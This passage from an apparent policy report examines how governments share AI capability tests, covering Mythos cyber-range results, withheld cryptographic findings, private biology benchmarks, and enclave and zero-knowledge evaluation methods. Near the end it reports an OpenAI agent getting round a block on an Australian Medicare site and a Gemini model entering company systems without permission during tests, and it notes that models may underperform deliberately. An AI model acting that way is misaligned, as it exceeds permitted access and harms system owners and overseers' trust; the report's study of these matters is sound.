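The other type uses a simulated network, called a cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and expected better results with a higher limit.

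Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes operational technology (the computers that control machinery). It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the machinery.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the test ranges had no human defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

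In May AISI tested a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Last Ones result is the weaker evidence of progress, because if both versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes could still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, since no model had done it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the new models then exceeded that trend too.

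Other governments could read all this without a testing institute of their own. They learned how Mythos compared with older models, what kind of network it could attack and which basic defences to check. AISI withheld the ranges themselves and published no method an attacker could use. Publication carried little risk because most attackers had no access to Mythos.

The results could also help settle arguments about Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In AISI's May tests, the newer Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. But a foreign government could not learn from a blog post which flaws Mythos would find in its own power grid or tax system. Somebody would have to run the model on those systems to find out.

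### Foreign defenders' access to Mythos

Anthropic offered that kind of defensive use through Project Glasswing. The launch partners it named were mostly large American technology companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. The export letters of June 2026 then set back access for foreign organisations. The government lifted those controls within weeks, but Anthropic had no duty to admit anyone. The clearest examples of foreign organisations with access are public testing bodies (AISI and later the EU's cyber security agency), rather than the banks and utilities that would suffer an attack.

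A bank in Frankfurt still benefits indirectly when an American partner uses Mythos to fix an operating system or a web browser, because the bank gets the fix with its next update. But this does not help with software the bank wrote itself, or with products from a small German supplier outside the programme. Infrastructure operators have the same problem, often with older and more specialised software.

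OpenAI made a similar choice in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

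Few of the world's hospitals and water plants can become trusted testers, and many would lack the staff to use the model well. A national cyber agency or an industry's shared security centre could use it for them and pass on the fixes. The AI company would then have to vet only one organisation per country or industry, and it could withdraw access if something went wrong.

### Allied guidance on industrial control systems

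Allied cyber agencies share advice on industrial control systems much more freely. Their joint guide from December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises operators to understand AI's particular weaknesses, check that a task needs AI, make named people responsible for it, maintain human oversight, and ensure that the system can fail safely.

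The agencies advise operators to prefer designs in which a plant sends data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. They also advise operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI and where the data goes. The agencies strongly doubt that a language model should make safety decisions in a plant.

An operator that follows the guide will produce network diagrams and equipment lists that stay sensitive for a long time, although the guide itself describes no real plant. Industrial equipment can run for decades, and an operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix. A flaw that most offices fix in a week may therefore remain in a power station for years. If a government publishes details of a flaw on the usual disclosure timetable, it could expose the operators that are slowest to fix it.

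The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a more urgent warning in June 2026. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as saying "the timeline is not years, it is months". The partners told company boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident. Any country can use this warning, but readers outside the five governments have to take the estimate on trust.

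### Weaknesses in cryptography

The usual disclosure routine works poorly for cryptography, the mathematics that protects online messages and payments. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who called it an ideal time for AI to become good at this work because the world was already replacing its older encryption.

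The discoveries behind the December dispute do affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance listed several unapproved encryption methods to find and remove. The list might give an attacker a clue, but only a weak one, because those methods were already unapproved.

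Some allies and companies learned more than others. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms either. The American company Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, also got a briefing. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes its chief executive as saying, "we can't give you all the details yet".

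EU governments seem to have received less. The Serbian outlet Kurir, in *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, relays a Politico report that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected the important facts to arrive late. An EU spokesman had said that Europe shared the American assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). If Politico is right, the EU endorsed an assessment it could not fully check.

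The dispute is about research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP, whose story appeared in Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

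On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. Anthropic (2026) says the companies restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

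The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, with time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it affects, but opposes slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a business interest in the subject.

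Goldwasser's argument is a convincing case against a long pause. AISI found that leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Britain expects its most important systems to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and no plausible pause in American laboratories would last until the old encryption is gone. But the argument doesn't address theft. An adversary that would eventually find a weakness on its own still gains months by stealing it, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved hackable.

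The risk of theft is mainly a reason to do the research under tighter security. According to Digg's summary of the Times report, the NSA also wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' own restrictions already partly meet this request, so the two sides may disagree less than the word "pause" suggests.

A weakness in an encryption method has to stay secret longer than an ordinary software flaw, because a patch can't fix the underlying mathematics and every program and device has to switch to a different method. Even after the switch, anyone who has already copied encrypted data can decrypt it later. According to an inequality proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is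 the number of years until someone can break it. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs four years to switch is safe only if the old encryption lasts at least another 24 years.

Withholding the names of the algorithms does little harm to most operators, because the advice to switch is the same whichever old method is weak. Allied cryptographers have a stronger case for receiving the details, since they advise whole governments on what to replace first. They also cannot check a reported weakness from a warning alone. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but checking a subtle speed-up may require experts to study the proof.

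### Why some biological tests stay private

Biologists withhold test questions partly because models may learn published ones and because the answers could help someone cause harm. This danger is greatest with practical questions. Textbooks describe standard methods, but experiments often fail for reasons that scientists learn to recognise only through experience. A good test of this skill collects knowledge that a beginner might take years to pick up.

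One way to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing it is to ask about related but safer knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The researchers removed the most sensitive material and considered US export rules before publishing it. Any institute can use the test, but a high score only suggests that a model may also have more dangerous knowledge. Developers can also now train on the questions, even by accident.

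*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) is more direct and has stricter access rules. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many of them with images. For each question, the model must select the true statements from a list and gets credit only if the whole selection is correct. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

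Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. The test's makers published the method, the scores and a few examples but kept the full set of questions private. AI developers and other testers can ask for access, and the makers decide whom to trust with the questions.

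These scores measure written answers rather than laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is four or five people in each. The trial suggests that a high test score can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models are now well over a year old, so the results are a weak reason to publish the test questions.

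An allied institute can directly ask the makers of this virology test to share it, without a treaty. Export controls may still apply if the unpublished questions contain technology for a listed pathogen. By contrast, Japan could not lawfully receive an American test that contained nuclear weapons secrets.

### Tiered access to biological data and models

Under tiered access, only users who pass certain checks can see the most sensitive material. US officials considered a similar system in 2011, when a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of research on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The officials could not quickly set up a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. The next year, the board dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in full. The Dutch government had also required one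 of the researchers to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal.

Current proposals would set up controls on biological data in advance. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would stay open, and the controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach AI models especially dangerous skills, such as predicting which genetic changes make a virus more harmful. Users would face stronger checks at each higher level. They would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system and could not take a copy away.

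Developers can also restrict who uses their models. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, discusses managed access, in which developers check who wants to use a tool and why. Managed access is harder once a tool is public. *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, put 13 of the 57 tools it assessed in its highest risk group, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

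Some developers publish a model but leave dangerous data out of its training. Evo 2's developers trained their open model on genetic sequences but excluded those of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Researchers later found that additional training could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out offers less protection if the same data is freely available elsewhere, which is an argument for controlling new data before anyone publishes it.

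Countries may find it hard to agree on tiers. Scientists in poorer countries often collect the samples behind important datasets, and a system that trusts only well-known institutions could deny them access to data from their own outbreaks. In negotiations on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which its members adopted in May 2025, poorer countries insisted that those who share samples should also get a share of the resulting vaccines. If rich countries kept restricted data for themselves too, some governments might stop sending samples, and everyone would learn about new diseases later. Secure systems that scientists in any country can apply to use would reduce this risk, provided that the reviewers come from more than a few rich countries.

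### How the three fields compare

The table separates cryptographic weaknesses from ordinary software flaws because they stay dangerous for much longer.

| Field | How fast information ages | Who mostly holds it | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Over decades, if at all | Governments | Atomic Energy Act in the US, and agreements under it |
| Software flaws | Within weeks of a fix in most offices; over years in some plants | Companies and independent researchers; intelligence agencies keep some | Mostly contracts and custom; export controls on some attack tools; China's reporting rules |
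| Cryptographic weaknesses | Over years, and longer for data already copied | AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies | Ordinary classification for what the government owns or controls; otherwise mostly voluntary restraint |
| Biology | Over decades for methods and data | Universities, companies and public databases | Export controls on listed pathogens and related technology; no "born secret" category |

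An ally that wants the content of AI tests on nuclear topics has to negotiate with the US government, which may be legally unable to share it. For a biology test, the ally can ask the university or non-profit that wrote the questions, which may agree within weeks or refuse without giving a reason. In cyber security, an ally can usually wait for the details of a flaw, as long as it gets the warning and the fix in time.

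Whoever holds information does not always decide alone what to share. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses but consulted the US government closely on what to disclose, and Britain learned of the discovery through an intelligence channel. An ally without such a channel would have needed good relations with both the companies and the US government to learn as much.

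## Ways to share a test without revealing its contents

An ally may need to rely on a test's result without having access to the test. Suppose Britain's AISI has written a private test, an American company owns the model being tested, and Japan wants to know whether the model is safe to use in its ministries. AISI will not show anyone the questions, the company will not share the weights, and Japan would prefer not to rely on either one's unverified report of the score.

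Normally the tester sends its questions to the AI company's computers, and the company promises not to keep them. Questions can still end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Testers have several ways to rely less on promises, though all of them still require some trust.

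### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

A proxy task is a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. To test whether a model could help thieves raid a nuclear store, a tester would first identify the skills the raid requires, such as combining guard schedules with camera positions. The tester might then ask the model to find weak points in the security of an invented art museum. AISI could give Japan the whole test, and Japan could run it on the public version of the model without having to trust anyone else's score.

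Japan would have to trust that results on the museum test predict results for the nuclear store. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accept that proxy tasks do not always predict real performance. They propose measuring how similar tasks are, then checking whether results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks. Their example of a strong prediction is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other task. That could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained, which seems too weak a basis for declaring a model safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also relies on proxy tasks but warns that developers may define dangerous levels of ability quite abstractly, which makes it hard to tell when a model has reached one.

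Proxy tasks also reveal little about safeguards, since a model may answer the museum question and refuse the nuclear one. Publishing the tasks lets developers train on them and shows which skills the tester is worried about. But testers already use proxy tasks on leading models, and Japan could start doing so now.

### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions in readable form and its answers as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but working backwards from the hash to the text is impractical. Websites check passwords this way, by hashing what the user types and comparing the result with a stored hash.

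In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash each of their answers together with its question, so an attacker can't prepare one list of hashed guesses for the whole test. A coordinator sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts return hashed answers to those they can answer. The coordinator drops any question that too few experts answered or whose hashed answers don't match, and publishes the rest without seeing a readable answer. Anyone with access to a model can then ask it the questions, hash its answers and count the matches.

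Japan could do this itself and would then have to trust only the experts. If the company reports the score instead, Japan must trust the company, because the scheme doesn't stop the company from lying. The scheme also can't detect when a model deliberately gives wrong answers.

The main weakness is that an attacker can hash one possible answer after another until a hash matches. The table assumes that each guess takes one second to check on one processor.

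| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time to try them all | With 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option multiple choice | 4 | 4 seconds | Under a second |
| Correct selection from five statements, as in the virology test | 32 | 32 seconds | Under a second |
| One of about a million possibilities | 1,000,000 | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |
| One of about ten billion possibilities | 10,000,000,000 | About 317 years | Under 4 months |

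On average, the attacker succeeds halfway through. Bricman suggests making the hash slow enough that each guess takes about a minute. This would extend the 12 days to almost two years, while an honest developer could still check 300 answers in five hours. But an attacker with 1,000 processors would need only about 17 hours.

A language model can also shorten the search, because even a model that rarely gets the right answer on the first try may include it among its hundred best guesses. Checking a hundred guesses takes less than two hours, even with the slow hash. The problem will get worse as models improve.

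Because the questions stay readable, they can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman considers adding many unimportant questions as decoys, but they would make the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all the important ones wrong, or 10% while getting them all right.

Hashing therefore suits questions with one short, exact answer from a huge range that a good model can't narrow down. An obscure technical identifier might qualify. Multiple-choice questions don't, because they have too few possible answers, and neither do questions about practical skill, because two correct explanations in different words have different hashes. The question's wording must be harmless by itself. The answer should also stop being sensitive within a few years, since a published hash can't be withdrawn, and this rules out questions about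 weapons design.

### Taking the model to a secure site

A developer can instead bring its model to the tester, as Anthropic did for the NNSA. The developer installs a copy on computers in a secure facility, where the tester asks the questions and marks the answers. Reviewers decide what information may leave the facility.

The developer must trust the site to protect the weights. The tester must trust that the copy it tests is the same model customers use, and must keep the developer's maintenance staff away from the logs. Japan sees only what the reviewers release, so it must trust both the developer and the tester.

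Few testers can get an unprotected copy of a leading company's closed weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received one just to keep a benchmark secret. For a test that contains nuclear weapons secrets, though, a government site is probably the only realistic choice, because cleared staff can lawfully read the answers there.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run the model on the test questions without showing the questions to the model's owner or the model to the questions' owner. It relies on a processor with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hash with its key. This signed record, called an attestation, lets outsiders check what software is running before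 they send any data.

For a test, AISI and the company would first agree on the software, which should release only the results. One of them would start the enclave, and both would check the attestation. AISI would then send its encrypted questions and the company its encrypted weights. The enclave would run the test, send the results to the agreed recipients, and shut down.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In place of real secrets, the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. It took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on and approving what would run.

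Google DeepMind announced a test involving real secrets on 27 August 2026. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, tested the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that had never been given to any model. The prompts came from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as cyber-attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

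A Singapore government institute has therefore tested a foreign company's closed model without showing the company its questions. That is very close to what AISI would need, but the institute still had to trust Google a good deal. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against the user, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation.

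AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code, and hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. To prevent this, OpenMined has software that lets a party hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data outside. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition was too much work for the pilot, and AVERI accepted the risk. AISI might also accept it for ordinary prompts, but for very sensitive ones it should insist on full inspection and a cloud that belongs to neither side.

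Even a perfect enclave prevents the developer from seeing which of its model's answers are dangerous. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's answers, but Google couldn't see the dangerous ones, so it couldn't fix them. It also couldn't have noticed a tester using the session to collect dangerous information. AISI would need to report serious failures to the company separately, which would mean giving up a little secrecy.

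Model size is another limit. The pilot ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The 2024 team warned that communication between many chips might leak information about the model, for example through the timing of messages. For now, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

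### Sharing only the result

AISI could send Japan a signed statement giving the model's version, its score, and the date of the test. This would reveal little beyond the score. A digital signature shows who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it. It does not show that the test was any good, or even that AISI ran it, so Japan has to take AISI's word for both.

The statement should include the test settings. When American, British and Singaporean teams tested a model together, they recorded settings such as the amount of randomness and the maximum length of an answer, according to Singapore AISI. Members of the international network could then discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Without such details, Japan could not tell whether two scores were comparable.

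In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. If the company also runs the model for its customers in an enclave, a user in Japan can check that it is the version that got the score. The researchers tried the method on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, using three public benchmarks. Their enclave couldn't use graphics chips and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics chip outside the enclave.

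This method requires trust in the enclave's manufacturer. AISI could repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware, which would make a false result much harder to produce. But the questions and weights would then leak if an attacker broke into any one of the machines.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produce the claimed result. Bricman hoped such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting their scores. However, they do not necessarily hide the test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing about the weights, but the evaluation text is public.

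These proofs also take a lot of computing. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards, took almost nine minutes for a text of 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies such proofs to the far larger DeepSeek-V3 but calls the process computationally intensive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that checks only samples of the calculation. That method does not yet rule out every forgery, and its proofs can expose some of the model's internal values.

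### The warhead test

Arms control has a similar problem. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to know that it is real, but the country can't let them learn its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement. It is hard for the inspectors to be sure of this because the device probably stays with the host between inspections.

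In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. They explain it with an example in which Alice wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, randomly chosen number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both buckets, he can be confident that the bags matched. He still doesn't know how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

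The 2014 paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* applies this idea to images made with neutrons. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the image that a reference warhead would produce. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. During the measurement, each object adds its own image to the negative. If the tested object matches the reference, both results are blank apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

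A host who presented a fake would have to prepare a special negative for it and hope the inspector paired the two. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Physicists have since demonstrated the technique on simple objects. Princeton University (2016) listed the problems to solve before anyone could use it on real warheads, including how to confirm that a warhead is genuine and how to take the measurements safely. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues add that without a trusted reference warhead the test shows only that the objects are identical, so they could all be empty containers. A failed test can also leak secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the result, and if the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the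 whole negative.

### What AI testers can borrow

The closest AI equivalent is checking that customers are using the model that AISI tested. This is easier than comparing warheads, because two exact copies of the weights have the same hash. Japan could choose at random, and at the last minute, which of the company's servers to check. Marleau and colleagues thought this kind of late choice was one of the most important parts of the warhead proposal.

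Japan could use the same method to check the quality of a hidden test. AISI would first publish a hash of the complete test, so that it could not swap questions later. Japan would then pick 50 questions at random and read them. If a tenth of the test's questions were worthless, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that the sample contained none of them. AISI would have to treat those 50 questions as partly exposed, and it could not offer this check for dangerous questions.

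The comparison with the warhead test fails for the main question, whether a model is dangerous. There is no reference copy of a dangerous model to match, and a low score may mean only that the testers asked poor questions or that the model deliberately underperformed. Even a tiny update changes a model's hash, so hash matching can't show that a new version behaves almost identically to the old one. An AI test also has to protect both the model and the questions, while the warhead test protects only the host's secret.

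Marleau and colleagues point out that in a classic zero-knowledge exchange, the person who receives the proof can't use it to convince anyone else. In arms control, other countries usually want to be convinced as well. Japan is an outsider, so it would benefit more from a public attestation from an enclave, which anyone who trusts the hardware can check.

### Verification between states

A British institute may be willing to trust an American chip in an American company's cloud, but China probably would not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the machines.

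*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Besides confirming test results, inspectors would need to know that a state developed and used its models as it claims, is not doing undeclared work in its known data centres, and has no hidden ones. Otherwise the state could submit a harmless model for testing and run a dangerous one elsewhere.

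The paper proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could provide some assurance fairly soon, but a state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

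Some of that research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for ways to show, without a processor that both sides trust, that a data centre has run only its declared work. It does not address whether the declared model would pass a safety test. The International Telecommunication Union's report *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a research concept for chips that enforce rules that several countries have agreed on and can update together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists mutually trusted data centres among the projects that need an early start. Starting early seems sensible even if cooperation with rivals never happens, because allies could use much of the same technology.

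### What has run on real models

The table lists the methods roughly in order of practical use, with what Japan would still have to trust in each case.

| Method | Furthest use so far | What Japan must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | Regular tests of leading models | That the harmless task predicts the dangerous one |
| Signed statement | Works with any test | The tester's honesty and skill |
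| Secure site | Claude, in a top-secret environment | The tester, the developer and the reviewers |
| Secure enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with real secrets on both sides | The hardware, the approved code and the quality of the questions |
| Attested result in a public log | Llama 3.1, with public benchmarks | The same as for an enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Small models, and a slow version for DeepSeek-V3 | The mathematics and the choice of test |
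| Hashed answers | A proposal on paper | The experts, and whoever reports the score |
| Technical checks between rival states | Mostly proposals and early research | Hardware that both sides have inspected |

### The law still applies

Hiding information from the other party does not change its legal status. Restricted Data remains so when encrypted, so a US laboratory could not put a test about nuclear weapons in an ordinary commercial cloud just because the enclave hides it from the cloud's owner. Rules on clearances and classification review could also cover the model's answers and any score that left the enclave. Hashed answers would probably face the strongest objections, because a match would confirm a suspected secret.

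Export law is more flexible because the Export Administration Regulations exclude some transfers of unclassified technology that stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient. But an enclave has to decrypt the questions to use them, so the parties should ask the Commerce Department whether the exclusion applies. They would need separate advice from the Energy Department if the questions contained reactor technology covered by Part 810.

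Export rules therefore affect where the enclave should be. If AISI's questions can lawfully leave Britain but an American company would need a licence to export its weights, the enclave should be in the United States. If the questions can't lawfully leave Britain without permission either, the parties will need approval from at least one government before they can use an enclave.

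## The argument for sharing

Enclaves and similar methods can make it safer to share a test, but they don't show that a government should want to. The case for sharing rests on four premises:

1. The harms cross borders.
2. No state can find every danger alone.
3. Common methods make results comparable and expose errors.
4. Governments can separate the useful part of a test from the dangerous part.

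Someone could accept the first three premises and still refuse to share, because helping an ally may not be worth the risk of leaking weapons knowledge. The premises also support different kinds of sharing, and the evidence is much stronger for some premises than for others.

### Harms that cross borders

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on questions about Australia. To answer one about public spending on medicines, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to act by itself) went to a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Some of the data was blocked, and the agent found a way around the block. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public data were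 aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the government does not believe the agent reached anyone's personal information.

The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing old tests for misbehaviour. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at a public address that researchers use to report security flaws. The agency took five more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

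This is good evidence for the premise. During an internal test, an American company's model got into an Australian government system. Australia had apparently not noticed, and a government taskforce is now looking into why. In a similar case, Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that Australia didn't need an international exchange of AI tests, because the damage was small and OpenAI could have told the agency directly. Even a strict duty to report breaches immediately would have shortened the 84-day delay by only 30 days, because OpenAI took the first 54 to notice the breach.

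Those 30 days still mattered, because the agency couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about. Calling only one agency might also have left other victims unwarned, since three more Australian systems may have been affected. Other developers run similar tests. Google's incident came a month before OpenAI's, so if Google had noticed it at the time and warned its competitors, OpenAI might have restricted its own agents before June.

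The breach is therefore a strong argument for sharing incident reports quickly with other testers as well as the victim. It has little bearing on whether governments should exchange test questions or give each other access to models.

### Dangers that one country would miss

Three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI institutes provide the best evidence that countries need each other's help. The network ran them to improve its members' testing practices, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

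| | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | Nine members | Nine members |
| Subject | Running the same tests | Safeguards in conversation | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed; two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
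| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, and 119 hacking tasks |

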